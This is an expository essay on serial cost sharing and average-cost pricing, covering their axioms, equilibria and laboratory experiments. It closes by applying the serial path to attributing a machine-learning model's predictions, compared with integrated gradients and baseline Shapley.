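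Group demand monotonicity seems reasonable wherever demanders can talk to each other, as two exhibitors at the same fair can. It applies to demands of any kind, so it needs no special rule for homogeneous goods. *Nearly Serial Sharing Methods* (2004) had already combined a group monotonicity condition with more familiar requirements and arrived at a very small class of rules close to the serial one.

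A larger demand also affects people outside the group. Under the Solidarity axiom in *On demand responsiveness in additive cost sharing* (Moulin and Sprumont, 2005), when one person demands more, a second should not pay more if a third pays less. The rules that satisfy it divide costs in proportion to rescaled demands, and they violate Dummy. The conflict arises among farms that share groundwater. If one farm pumps more, the water table drops, raising one neighbour's pumping costs and lowering another's drainage costs. A rule that charges people only for costs they affect will tend to raise the first neighbour's bill and lower the second's.

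The conflict eases if the axiom applies only to submodular costs, for which a larger demand for one good never raises the marginal cost of another. The working version of the paper, *On Demand Responsiveness in Additive Cost Sharing* (2004), finds that the restricted axiom characterizes a class of rules that includes both the serial and the Shapley-Shubik rules.

### When the cost function rises

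In their 1994 comparison of average-cost pricing with serial cost sharing, Moulin and Shenker characterize average-cost pricing by Additivity and monotonicity in the cost function. This monotonicity requires that nobody pay less when the cost function goes up and the demands stay the same.

The serial rule violates it. If the engineer at the well raises the estimated cost of 3 units and leaves the cost of 6 units at 36, the smallest farm pays more and the two larger farms pay less. The larger farms gain from a technology that is worse at one level of output and no better at any other. The average-cost shares stay the same.

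The proof that monotonicity leads to average-cost pricing is short. Suppose two cost functions agree at the total demand Q and differ elsewhere. Let a third function equal the higher of the two at every output, so it also agrees with them at Q. By monotonicity, moving from either original function to the third can't lower any share, and since the total is the same, no share can change. The shares therefore depend only on the demands and on c(Q). If everyone pays for their own units when all units cost the same, the shares must be proportional to the demands. Moulin and Shenker also characterize average-cost pricing with a version of consistency in place of monotonicity.

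This is a weaker argument against the serial rule than it looks, because someone who thinks every farm has an equal claim to the cheap early units will not want a rule that ignores what those units cost.

### How much weight each requirement can bear

| Property | Aumann-Shapley | Shapley-Shubik | Serial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additivity and Dummy | yes | yes | yes |
| Scale invariance | yes | yes | no |
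| Demand monotonicity | only if marginal costs do not fall | yes | yes |
| Group demand monotonicity | no | no | yes |
| Upper bound for a homogeneous good | no | no | yes |
| Average-cost pricing for a homogeneous good | yes | no | no |
| Unaffected by splitting or merging | yes | no | no |

Scale invariance matters most when the goods have no common unit. Demand monotonicity is most compelling when demanders report their own demands and nobody can check whether they use what they order. A meter that records actual use makes it harder to order units and throw them away, but someone may still find it unfair that a neighbour used more and paid less.

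The two requirements for homogeneous goods have drawn more criticism. Sun and Sundararajan call average-cost pricing a "partial domain axiom" because it restricts the rule in only some of the cases it covers. They cite Friedman and Moulin's argument that this makes the axiom unnatural. The complaint applies equally to the upper bound, so it weakens the axiomatic case for the serial rule as much as the one for the Aumann-Shapley rule. A group that shares a laboratory may never face a homogeneous cost, and could reasonably ask why such costs should determine how it divides its bill.

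However, people have clearer views about sharing water than about sharing a container whose length, width and height belong to different firms, and Additivity carries those views over to the harder case. Both requirements can also be defended independently of the theorem. Average-cost pricing follows from wanting users to gain nothing by splitting their demands. The upper bound reflects the view that a small user's bill should have a limit that other users cannot raise.

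A more practical objection is that the theorem covers all cost functions, whereas most groups divide the cost of one particular technology. Sun and Sundararajan point out that several rules may satisfy the same requirements on a narrower class of costs, so a uniqueness result over all costs may not settle the choice. If marginal costs rise, for example, the Aumann-Shapley rule satisfies scale invariance, demand monotonicity and average-cost pricing together, a combination that the theorem rules out for cost functions in general.

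At the well, a farm cannot pay less by asking for more under either the serial rule or average-cost pricing, and the units are the same for everyone. The farms still have to choose between a rule that limits what a small user pays and a rule under which nobody gains by splitting a demand. They can use the rule with the limit if they know who is really behind each order.

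## When demanders choose how much to ask for

So far, the farms at the well have had fixed demands. In practice, a farm considers what it will have to pay before deciding how much water to order, so the rule for dividing the bill also affects the total. Economists study this as a game in which each demander i picks q_i to maximize b_i(q_i) − x_i(q), the money value of its units minus its cost share. That share may depend on everyone's demands. A Nash equilibrium is a list of demands at which no demander can gain by changing only its own.

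### The charge for one more unit

A demander who considers a slightly larger order compares the value of the extra unit with the amount it adds to its own share. For a homogeneous good, demander i's serial share is the integral of c'(T(s)) from 0 to q_i, where T(s) is the total supplied at level s. Hence

$$\frac{\partial x_i}{\partial q_i} = c'(T(q_i)) = c'(q^i),$$

where q^i is again the intermediate total when demander i drops out. Larger demands don't affect that total, so they don't affect i's charge for another unit either.

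Under average-cost pricing, differentiating q_i·c(Q)/Q gives a weighted average of the average cost and the marginal cost:

$$\frac{\partial x_i}{\partial q_i} = \Big(1-\frac{q_i}{Q}\Big)\frac{c(Q)}{Q} + \frac{q_i}{Q}\,c'(Q).$$

An extra unit adds c'(Q) to the total cost. If unit costs rise with output, the average cost is below c'(Q), so under average-cost pricing every demander pays too little for an extra unit and the others pay the difference. The serial rule charges the largest demander c'(Q) for an extra unit, because q^n = Q. Smaller demanders still pay less than that, so the serial rule only partly solves the problem.

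### Three equal users and two unequal ones

Suppose three users value each unit at 12 and the cost is c(Q) = Q². The total surplus, 12Q − Q², is largest at Q = 6, where it is 36.

Under average-cost pricing, user i's marginal charge is Q + q_i. Each user orders until this charge equals 12, the value of a unit, so each orders 3 units. The total is then Q = 9 and the surplus is 108 − 81 = 27. The last unit adds 18 to the cost but is worth only 12 to the user who orders it. Under the serial rule, the marginal charge at equal demands is c'(3q) = 6q, which equals 12 at q = 2. The total is then 6 and the surplus is 36, the maximum possible.

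The gap widens with the number of users. With eleven such users, average-cost pricing leads to a total of 11 units and a surplus of 11, while the serial rule still leads to 6 units and a surplus of 36.

Now suppose there are two users, who value each unit at 6 and 12.

| | Average-cost pricing | Serial rule |
|---|---|---|
| Demands | 0 and 6 | 1.5 and 4.5 |
| Cost shares | 0 and 36 | 4.5 and 31.5 |
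| Surplus of the user with value 6 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Surplus of the user with value 12 | 36 | 22.5 |
| Total surplus | 36 | 27 |

Average-cost pricing is efficient here. It gives all 6 units to the user who values them most, because the marginal charge of 6 deters the other user from asking for any. Under the serial rule the total is also 6 units, but 1.5 of them go to the user who values each unit at 6 rather than the one who values it at 12, which accounts for the loss of 9.

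With the same cost function and two users whose values are a1 ≤ a2, the serial rule gives a larger total surplus than average-cost pricing when a1 is more than about 74% of a2. The user with the lower value does better under the serial rule whether or not the total is larger. That user's surplus is a1²/8 under the serial rule, however much the other user wants, and at most a1²/9 under average-cost pricing.

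### Reaching the equilibrium by elimination

Under the serial rule, demanders can find their equilibrium demands with little guesswork about one another. Moulin and Shenker (1992) assume that the cost function is convex and that demanders have convex, monotonic preferences. With monotonic preferences, demanders like more of the good and a lower bill. With convex preferences, roughly, each further unit is worth no more money to them than the one before. Under these assumptions the game is dominance solvable, which means that demanders can rule out every demand that is worse than some alternative whatever the others do, then repeat this with the remaining demands until only one list of demands is left.

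For example, suppose the farms at the well value each unit at 6, 10 and 12, with c(y) = y² as before.

1. When a farm's holding has reached s, the total supplied is at most 3s, so its marginal charge is at most 6s. This is less than 6 until s = 1. Every farm therefore gains from ordering at least 1 unit, whatever the others do.
2. Since the others order at least 1, any order above 1 unit brings the total above 3 and the marginal charge above 6. The farm that values a unit at 6 therefore orders exactly 1.
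3. With that demand settled, the total at level s is at most 1 + 2s for the two remaining farms. Their marginal charge is at most 2(1 + 2s), which is less than 10 until s = 2. Both order at least 2 units.
4. Beyond 2 units, the total exceeds 5 and the marginal charge exceeds 10. The farm that values a unit at 10 therefore orders exactly 2.
5. The last farm faces a marginal charge of 2(3 + s), which reaches 12 at s = 3.

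The farms order 1, 2 and 3 units, and their bills are again 3, 11 and 22. The same steps work in general. Each demander works out what it would order if everyone ordered the same amount and split the cost equally. The demander with the smallest such order settles on it, and the others repeat the calculation with that demand fixed. Small demanders need to reason little about the others, but the largest has to trust that everyone else has done the calculation.

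A demander who could commit to an order before the others chose would gain no advantage either, because the outcome would be the same. Chen (2003), in *An experimental study of serial and average cost pricing mechanisms*, attributes this result to Moulin and Shenker. It fails under average-cost pricing, where a demander who commits to a large order can make the others order less.

### Coalitions and the claim of uniqueness

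Moulin and Shenker also prove that, in equilibrium, no group of demanders can all benefit by changing their orders together. The reason is easiest to see when benefits are measured in money and marginal cost strictly rises. Suppose a group departs from the equilibrium. To find a member who doesn't gain, take the smallest of the old and new demands of those who changed. If it is someone's new demand, that person has cut their order. Their bill depends only on their own demand and the smaller ones, and the smaller ones are unchanged, so the result for them is the same as if they had cut their order alone, which can't benefit them in equilibrium. If it is someone's old demand, that person has raised their order. Every extra unit costs them more than their last equilibrium unit, which was worth only what they paid for it.

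The theorem doesn't cover side payments. In the example with values 6 and 12, the larger user's surplus would rise by 13.5 if the smaller user ordered nothing, and the smaller user would lose 4.5. Any payment between those amounts would leave both better off. The theorem also assumes that the farms can't pass water to each other. If the farms that want 1 and 3 units each order 2, and the first passes its extra unit to the second, they pay 24 together instead of 25. De Frutos therefore recommends the ordinary serial rule only where someone can easily monitor each user's consumption.

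Under average-cost pricing, a group can gain by changing its demands together, even without payments or swaps. In the example with three equal users, each gets a surplus of 9 when all ask for 3 units, but each would get 12 if all asked for 2.

Moulin and Shenker also make the stronger claim that no smooth rule other than serial cost sharing has a unique Nash equilibrium for every possible list of preferences. A rule is smooth if shares change with demands without jumps or kinks. Chen states the result with two further conditions, that the rule must treat demanders alike and charge more for larger demands.

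De Frutos cites a result by Watts that, with convex costs, average-cost pricing also has a unique equilibrium if the good and money are both normal, meaning that someone who becomes richer wants no less of either. Uniqueness is therefore no reason for a group with these ordinary preferences to prefer the serial rule. The dominance and coalition results are better arguments for it, because they concern how people reach the equilibrium and whether they stay there.

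### Increasing returns

The elimination argument works only if marginal cost rises with output. In the first step, the farms could be sure of a low marginal charge because the total was at most 3s. If marginal cost falls with output, a small total means a high marginal charge, and a farm can't tell how much to order until it knows how much the others will order.

De Frutos proves that, when the cost function is strictly concave, a smooth rule that charges strictly more for larger demands must be dictatorial if it has an equilibrium for all convex and monotone preferences. Such a rule cannot treat demanders alike. Equilibrium can fail because successive units get cheaper, so a demander may be equally happy with a small order and a large one. A small change elsewhere can then make the demander jump from one to the other.

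De Frutos repeats an example of Moulin's that shows how demands can fail to settle. The first 10 units of output cost 2 each, and further units cost 0.5 each. Each user pays the marginal cost for every unit, and the users split any shortfall equally. User A values the first 2 units at 1 each and further units at 0.25. User B values roughly the first 7 at 3 each and further units at 0.2.

If A orders nothing, B orders 10 to reach the lower price. A then faces a price of 0.5 and orders 2. B now needs only 8 units to keep the total at 10, so it cuts its order to 8. A small order is then no longer worthwhile for A, so A goes back to ordering nothing and the cycle starts again.

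De Frutos shows that when users simply maximize benefit minus payment, as in all the examples so far, the decreasing serial rule, which works down from the largest demand, always has at least one equilibrium. If there are several, the one with the smallest demands is best for everyone and is the only one where no group can gain by changing its demands together.

The ordinary serial rule also always has an equilibrium under this assumption, while average-cost and marginal-cost pricing may have none. De Frutos takes this result from Moulin's 1996 paper *Cost-Sharing under Increasing Returns*. Of the four rules that paper compares, only the serial and Shapley-Shubik rules guarantee an equilibrium when users treat both money and the good as normal.

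If all users have the same preferences, an equilibrium of either serial rule gives the best outcome available to the group. The ordinary serial rule then charges each user the marginal cost, c'(Q), for a small increase in demand, whether costs are convex or concave.

### Different goods

When the goods differ, the path integral for the additive serial rule gives a similar marginal charge. For a small increase in q_i, demander i pays the marginal cost of good i at the point where every larger demand has been cut back to q_i.

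Friedman (2002), in *Strategic properties of heterogeneous serial cost sharing*, proves that the serial rule keeps its unique equilibrium, dominance solvability and resistance to coalitions when the goods differ. But Friedman also finds that many other rules for different goods share these properties, so the properties no longer distinguish the serial rule from them.

They can't settle the choice of units either, because the theorem holds whichever units measure the goods.

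### Sharing a network link

The cost of using a shared resource can be something other than money, such as delay on a network link. Shenker (1995), in *Making greed work in networks*, assumes that users choose their sending rates selfishly and can be influenced only through the switch, the device that decides which waiting packet of data to send next. In the model, packets from many users arrive at random times at a single server. Shenker finds that the outcome depends crucially on the order in which the switch serves the packets.

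If the server handles on average 1 packet per unit of time and packets arrive at a total rate of y, the standard formula for the average number of packets in the system is c(y) = y/(1 − y). This function is convex and grows without limit as y approaches 1. Each user's cost share is the average number of its own packets waiting or in service.

First-in, first-out service sends packets in order of arrival. Each user's share of the queue is then proportional to its sending rate, which is average-cost pricing. Fair Queuing, which Shenker proposed as an alternative, corresponds to the serial rule. Chen, Razzolini and Turocy (2007) explain the correspondence through priority classes in *Congestion allocation for distributed networks*. The top class takes all the packets of the user with the lowest rate, and packets from every other user at that same rate. The next class takes the remaining packets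 of the user with the second-lowest rate, and packets at an equal rate from each faster user, and so on. Packets in a higher class go first, interrupting those in a lower class if necessary.

Suppose three users send at rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The top class carries 0.1 from each, and the average queue for a load of 0.3 is about 0.43, or 0.14 per user. The second class carries another 0.1 from each of the two faster users and adds 0.57 to the queue. The third class carries the last 0.1 from the fastest user and adds 0.5. Splitting each class's queue equally among its users gives the serial shares.

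| Average queue | Sends 0.1 | Sends 0.2 | Fastest user |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-in, first-out, fastest user sends 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Fair Queuing, fastest user sends 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.93 |
| First-in, first-out, fastest user sends 0.65 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 13.00 |
| Fair Queuing, fastest user sends 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 18.43 |

If the fastest user sends at 0.8, the total load exceeds the link's capacity. Under first-in, first-out service, everyone's queue then grows without limit, while under Fair Queuing the two slower users are unaffected. Chen and colleagues point out that first-in, first-out service rewards aggressive users, who can take a much larger share of the link by altering their software to respond less to congestion. At the time of their paper, most internet routers used first-in, first-out service, although some Cisco routers also offered Fair Queuing.

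### What people do in the laboratory

Users of a network rarely know each other's preferences, or even how their own delay depends on what others send. Experiments can test whether people find the equilibrium without this information.

In Chen's experiment, 484 subjects played in pairs. Each player asked for between 1 and 12 units, and the pair shared a cost of Q², where Q was their total demand. A unit was worth 16.1 to one player and 20.1 to the other. In equilibrium, they demand 4 and 6 units respectively under the serial rule, and 4 and 8 under average-cost pricing.

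In one treatment, players had a full table of payoffs and met a new partner in each of eight rounds. In the other four, they played 150 rounds with either fixed or random partners, learned only their own payoffs, and did not know that the game was about sharing a cost. In two of these four treatments, one player could change its demand only every fifth round, which in effect made it the first mover. Moving first raises that player's equilibrium demand under average-cost pricing to 12 and lowers the other's to 2, while the serial equilibrium stays the same.

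The table averages the results over sessions or, for fixed partners, over pairs. Efficiency is the players' earnings as a percentage of the most they could have earned together.

| Treatment | Equilibrium choices: serial | Equilibrium choices: average-cost | Efficiency: serial | Efficiency: average-cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full payoff table | 71% | 70% | 84% | 81% |
| Own payoff only, random partners | 56% | 16% | 80% | 63% |
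| Same, one player slower | 53% | 5% | 79% | 67% |
| Own payoff only, fixed partners | 67% | 22% | 80% | 62% |
| Same, one player slower | 54% | 9% | 79% | 70% |

People found the equilibrium about equally often under the serial and average-cost rules when they had a payoff table, but did much better under the serial rule when they didn't. Chen explains this with a stricter condition than dominance, in which one action overwhelms another if its worst possible payoff is better than the other's best. Someone who sees only their own payoffs can learn to drop an overwhelmed action by trying both, but to spot a dominated action they must compare the payoffs of both actions against the same choices by others. Eliminating overwhelmed actions is enough to solve the serial game but not the average-cost game.

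The efficiency results need more caution. The ratio of the two players' values is 0.80, above the 0.74 threshold at which the serial equilibrium becomes more efficient, so the parameters favour the serial rule. In equilibrium, efficiency would be 87.6% under the serial rule and 83.7% under the other. The observed gaps of 9 to 18 points in the treatments without a payoff table are much larger than this 3.9-point difference, so most of the difference must come from how people learned.

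Chen also simulated learning in nine settings with different benefit and cost functions. Play reached equilibrium faster under the serial rule in most of them, but only slightly faster when the value of successive units increased. In eight of the nine settings, the two rules give the same equilibrium payoffs, so Chen does not expect the efficiency advantage to hold everywhere.

### More players, and a problem with the benchmark

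Chen, Razzolini and Turocy tested a harder game, in which 240 subjects played in groups of four for 50 rounds, with new groups in every round. The four players valued a unit at 48, 54, 58 and 60. Under serial cost sharing, the elimination steps lead to demands of 6, 7, 8 and 9, a total of 30. Average-cost pricing leads to a total of 44. Because players could ask only for whole units, the game under average-cost pricing has 19 equilibria, and the experimenters counted a choice as correct if it was within one unit of 4, 10, 14 or 16 for the four players in that order.

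| | Serial | Average-cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full information: equilibrium choices | 50% | 23% |
| Full information: average distance from equilibrium | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Own payoff only: equilibrium choices | 19% | 16% |
| Own payoff only: average distance from equilibrium | 2.9 | 3.9 |

The serial rule now does better even with full information, although equilibrium choices are counted more generously for average-cost pricing. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the payoff table, which makes a two-player game easy but isn't practical with four types of player. When people knew only their own payoffs, few reached the exact equilibrium under either rule. The evidence that the rules differ in equilibrium choices is weak (p = 0.083), but the difference in distance from equilibrium is clearer (p = 0.016).

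The order in which people learned also matches the theory. Under the serial rule with limited information, players with the lowest value converged fastest, followed by those with the second-lowest value. Once the small demanders settle, the next one faces a simpler problem. Players showed no such order under average-cost pricing, where each player's experiments change everyone else's payoffs.

Chen and colleagues report efficiencies of 84–87% for the serial rule and 58–66% for average-cost pricing with full information. With limited information, the figures are 73–77% and 49–63%. They say the equilibria themselves are about equally efficient, at around 96%, because players received fixed payments that made total equilibrium earnings equal.

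This comparison is misleading because it divides equilibrium earnings of 850, which include the fixed payments, by a maximum of 881, which does not. Without the payments, total benefit minus cost is 770 in the serial equilibrium and 568 in the main average-cost equilibrium, or 87% and 64% of the maximum. The serial rule's higher efficiency in this experiment may therefore come largely from a better equilibrium, and the evidence that people learn more easily under it comes from their choices rather than from the higher efficiency.

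In an experiment by Razzolini, Reksulak and Dorsey, each person played the serial game against three computerized players. Dorsey and Razzolini circulated an early version of the study in 1999. Subjects knew their own payoffs and cost shares but not the other players' preferences. Chen and colleagues report that the allocations were almost efficient, and that choosing at the same time worked no better overall than choosing in turn. Using computerized players removed much of the difficulty, because they never had to learn.

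Gailmard and Palfrey (2005) compared the serial rule with two voluntary contribution schemes for public goods from which a provider can exclude people, such as a park with a gate. One of these schemes, which returns any excess in proportion to what people offered, was significantly more efficient than the serial rule. Another visitor to the park, unlike more demand at the well, doesn't raise the cost for anyone. The serial rule's main strength in the congestion experiments, protection from other people's large demands, is therefore worth little there.

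## Explaining a model's prediction with the serial path

When we explain a prediction, the model F replaces the cost function. F turns a list of input features x = (x1, ..., xn) into one number, such as an applicant's probability of default or an image classifier's score for "dog". The baseline x′ replaces zero demand, and the displacement of feature i, d_i = x_i − x′_i, replaces demand i. Unlike demands, displacements can be negative. The attributions divide the change F(x) − F(x′) among the features.

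Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). They argue that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they implicitly compare the outcome with a case where the cause is absent, and that the baseline represents this case. They recommend a baseline for which the model's prediction is neutral, such as a black image for object recognition.

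The gradient at the input can't explain a prediction by itself, just as the marginal cost at the final point can't divide a bill. Their example is a model that rises with its only feature until the feature reaches 1 and then stays flat. If the feature goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero. Integrated gradients solves this by averaging the gradient over the straight line from baseline to input:

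$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha .$$

### The serial attribution

On the serial path, all features leave their baselines together. Each moves towards its input value at the same speed and stops when it arrives. Let s_i be 1 if the displacement of feature i is positive and −1 if it is negative. At level t, feature i has the value

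$$\gamma_i(t) = x'_i + s_i\min(t, |d_i|),$$

and its attribution is

$$A_i = s_i\int_0^{|d_i|} \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(\gamma(t))\,dt .$$

Ward and colleagues list the serial path as one possible way to explain a model, along with the straight line and the edge paths of baseline Shapley.

Suppose F = x1·x2, the baseline is (5, 1) and the input is (3, 2). The output rises from 5 to 6, while feature 1 falls by 2 and feature 2 rises by 1. The serial path is (5 − t, 1 + t) until t = 1. Feature 2 then stays at 2 while feature 1 continues from 4 down to 3.

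Feature 1 gets minus the integral of 1 + t from 0 to 1, which is −1.5. It gets another −2 for the rest of its fall, for a total of −3.5. Feature 2 gets the integral of 5 − t from 0 to 1, which is 4.5. The attributions add up to 1, the change in the prediction. Integrated gradients and baseline Shapley both give −3 and 4.

### Calculating it

For a real model, a program replaces the integral with a sum over small steps:

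1. Compute the displacements and sort their sizes. The distinct non-zero sizes are the breakpoints, the levels at which one or more features stop.
2. Cut the levels from 0 to the largest size into steps, with a step boundary at every breakpoint.
3. For each step, evaluate the gradient of F at the middle of the step. Multiply each partial derivative by the amount its feature changes during the step, which is zero if the feature has already stopped.
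4. Add up the products for each feature.
5. Compare the sum of all attributions with F(x) − F(x′). If the two differ by too much, use smaller steps.

For F = x1·x2 at (1, 3) from a zero baseline, the breakpoints are 1 and 3. Two steps, one per segment, give the exact attributions of 0.5 and 2.5. Two equal steps of 1.5 ignore the breakpoint at 1 and give 0.75 and 2.625. These add up to 3.375 instead of 3, so the attributions fail the check. Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it, because errors in different attributions can cancel.

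One gradient evaluation gives the partial derivatives for all features, so the number of model runs it needs doesn't grow with the number of features. Sundararajan and colleagues report that integrated gradients takes 20 to 300 evaluations. The serial path takes about as many, but needs at least one for each segment if the steps follow the breakpoints. A greyscale image with brightness levels from 0 to 255 and a black baseline has at most 255 breakpoints, however many pixels it has. When the features are continuous, almost every feature has its own breakpoint, so it is more practical to use a few hundred equal steps and let some of them cross breakpoints.

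Baseline Shapley uses only the model's outputs, but it requires many evaluations. With 10 features, the exact calculation takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 evaluations, one for each combination of baseline and input values. With the 10,000 pixels of a 100 × 100 image, a single order takes 10,000 evaluations, and the rule averages over all possible orders, so in practice a user has to sample a few orders and accept some random error.

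Decision trees are awkward for both path methods, because a tree's output jumps at thresholds and is flat elsewhere. Ward and colleagues use an extension of integrated gradients that credits each jump to the feature whose threshold the line crosses. If the line crosses several features' thresholds at once, the extension uses Shapley's formula to divide the jump among them. The same method would work on the serial path. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, object that the extension merely reverts to baseline Shapley at those points. They recommend baseline Shapley as the more generally applicable method, since tree-based models are so common.

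### The images along the way

Both methods evaluate the model on synthetic inputs. With a black baseline, integrated gradients uses dimmed copies of the image, in which every pixel has the same fraction of its final brightness. The serial path uses copies in which brightness is capped. Pixels darker than the cap have their final brightness, and all brighter pixels are set to the cap, which rises until the brightest pixel reaches its final brightness.

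| Brightness of four pixels | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input image | 40 | 100 | 180 | 250 |
| Integrated gradients, halfway | 20 | 50 | 90 | 125 |
| Serial path, halfway | 40 | 100 | 125 | 125 |
| Baseline Shapley, after adding B and D | 0 | 100 | 0 | 250 |

Under a low ceiling, the picture is almost uniformly grey, with detail only in the darkest areas. Brighter areas gain detail as the ceiling rises. A dark pixel's attribution therefore comes entirely from gradients at the early, nearly blank images, while a bright pixel's attribution also includes gradients at images that are almost complete. Under integrated gradients, every pixel's attribution includes gradients from the whole range between black and the final image.

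Clipping also changes colours. An orange pixel with red, green and blue values of 240, 120 and 30 is grey while the ceiling is below 30. At a ceiling of 100, its values are 100, 100 and 30, a dark yellow. It turns orange only after the ceiling passes 120, when red alone keeps rising. Halfway along the straight line, its values are 120, 60 and 15, a darker version of the same orange.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, favour the straight line on this point. They say it produces versions of the image at different intensities, while baseline Shapley is likely to produce less realistic mixtures of black and real pixels. They don't discuss clipped images, which are smoother than these mixtures but still unlike ordinary photographs.

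### A model that levels off

The function F = min(1, x1 + x2) rises with the sum of its features until the sum reaches 1 and then stays flat. With a zero baseline and an input of (1, 3), the output rises from 0 to 1.

On the serial path, both features rise together, and the sum reaches 1 when each is at 0.5. The output doesn't change after that, so each feature gets 0.5. On the straight line, feature 2 moves three times as fast as feature 1. The sum reaches 1 at (0.25, 0.75), so integrated gradients attributes 0.25 to feature 1 and 0.75 to feature 2. Baseline Shapley gives 0.5 each, because either feature alone can bring the output to 1 and each comes first in half of the orders.

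| Function and input, zero baseline | Serial | Integrated gradients | Baseline Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, x1 + x2) at (1, 3) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| min(1, x1 + x2) at (0.3, 3) | 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.15 and 0.85 |
| (x1 + x2)³ at (5, 1) | 212 and 4 | 180 and 36 | 170 and 46 |

The serial path and baseline Shapley agree in the first row, but they differ when feature 1 is too small to reach the limit alone. The last row uses an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, who consider the 5 to 1 split of integrated gradients a bit more principled than baseline Shapley's split. The 5 to 1 split follows from proportionality, the attribution version of average-cost pricing. The serial path's split is much further from 5 to 1 than baseline Shapley's, because feature 2 stops at 1, before most of the growth in the cube.

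How much this counts against the serial path depends on whether the features are amounts of the same thing. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) concede that proportionality at first seems more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining models.

### The usual axioms

Researchers commonly judge attribution methods by five requirements, and the serial path meets all of them:

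- Completeness: the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′). This is the adding-up property of every path rule.
- Linearity: the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their separate attributions. This extends Additivity to weights, and it holds because the serial path depends only on the baseline and the input, not on the model.
- Dummy: a feature that never affects the output gets zero, as under every path rule.
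- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions, even if their internal structure differs. The path integral uses only the gradient of F with respect to its inputs, which is the same for both networks.
- Symmetry preservation: if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal baselines and equal input values, they get equal attributions.

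The serial path preserves symmetry. If two features have the same baseline value and the same input value, they have equal displacements and move together for the whole path. If swapping them also never changes F, its partial derivatives in the two features are equal wherever the features have the same value, so their integrals are equal.

Completeness requires care with neural networks because they often have kinks. Lerma and Lucas (2021) point out in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that the 2017 paper's condition, a continuous function with a gradient almost everywhere, is too weak to guarantee completeness. Cantor's staircase meets this condition and rises from 0 to 1, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the slope gives 0.

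They prove completeness for functions that can't change faster than some fixed rate, provided the gradient exists at almost every point of the path. Their result covers smooth paths, and applying it to each segment extends it to the serial path. The gradient condition can fail for max(x1, x2), which has no gradient where the two features are equal, because the serial path runs along that line whenever both features rise from the same baseline.

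The serial path satisfies linearity, but some newer alternatives to the straight line generally do not. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) describes several of the newer paths. One gradually sharpens a blurred image, and others travel through the internal space of a generative model so that the intermediate inputs look realistic. At each step, guided integrated gradients changes the features with small gradients, so its path depends on the model. This generally breaks linearity for the same reason that the Moulin-Shenker rule loses Additivity.

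### The claim that only the straight line preserves symmetry

Sundararajan and colleagues call the straight line canonical, partly because of a theorem that integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry. The serial path is a natural counterexample, since it preserves symmetry but bends whenever the displacements differ in size. For F = x1·x2 at (1, 3) from zero, the serial path gives the two variables unequal attributions. Symmetry preservation doesn't require equal attributions here because the two variables have different input values, even though the function is symmetric.

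Lerma and Lucas show that the argument for the theorem establishes only that a path preserving symmetry must keep two features equal throughout if they have equal baselines and equal input values. If one such feature gets ahead of the other for part of the path, one can construct a symmetric function that changes only during that part, and the two features get different attributions. This condition does not restrict features with different endpoints, so it allows the serial path as well as the straight line.

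Their own counterexample is a straight line with a curved term added to each feature. The size of the term depends on the squared differences between the two baselines and between the two input values, so it is zero exactly when symmetry preservation applies. They call the construction artificial and see no reason to replace straight lines without justification.

A feature can also turn back along the curved path, despite a sign factor meant to prevent this. With an input of (1, 3) and a baseline of zero, feature 1 first falls to about −0.56 and then climbs to 1. A smaller curved term would fix this. The serial path doesn't have this problem, and Friedman and Moulin had analysed it in 1999 for reasons unrelated to this dispute.

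Lundstrom and Razaviyayn found that strengthening the symmetry requirement was not enough to restore the uniqueness claim. They restored it by also requiring affine scale invariance, which extends scale invariance to changes of zero point, as when converting Fahrenheit to Celsius. Integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies both requirements among path methods in which no feature reverses direction along the path.

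Together, the two requirements force a straight path when every feature moves. Changing units and zero points turns any such problem into one where all baselines are 0 and all input values are 1. Every pair of features then has equal endpoints, so symmetry preservation requires all the features to move together, which is a straight line. The line stays straight when converted back to the original units and zero points.

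The theorem covers the serial path, since its definition of a path allows corners. The serial path also meets the part of the new requirement that concerns zero points, because it measures every move from the baseline. It fails the requirement only when the size of a unit changes, as the serial rule for costs does.

The argument that the straight line is the unique choice therefore depends on how much scale invariance matters for the model's features. It matters a great deal for a model that combines age with income, and much less for one whose inputs are all pixel brightnesses on a common scale. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves think a single best attribution method is unlikely, and expect that properties suited to other contexts would rule out integrated gradients.

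### Raising a feature never lowers its attribution

The main attraction of the serial path is demand monotonicity. Sundararajan and Najmi's version for models requires F to be monotone only in the feature in question, so F may fall as the other features rise. The serial path has this property for the same reason that the serial rule does. The property also holds for a feature below its baseline, because raising the feature shortens its path and moves its negative attribution towards zero.

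Baseline Shapley also has the property, but takes much more computation when there are many features. Integrated gradients lacks it. Suppose a model predicts how many people can ride on an outing as F = min(x1, 2·x2), where x1 is the number of people and x2 is the number of tandem bicycles.

| People and tandems | Riders | Serial | Integrated gradients | Baseline Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
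| 8 and 3 | 6 | 6 and 0 | 0 and 6 | 3 and 3 |

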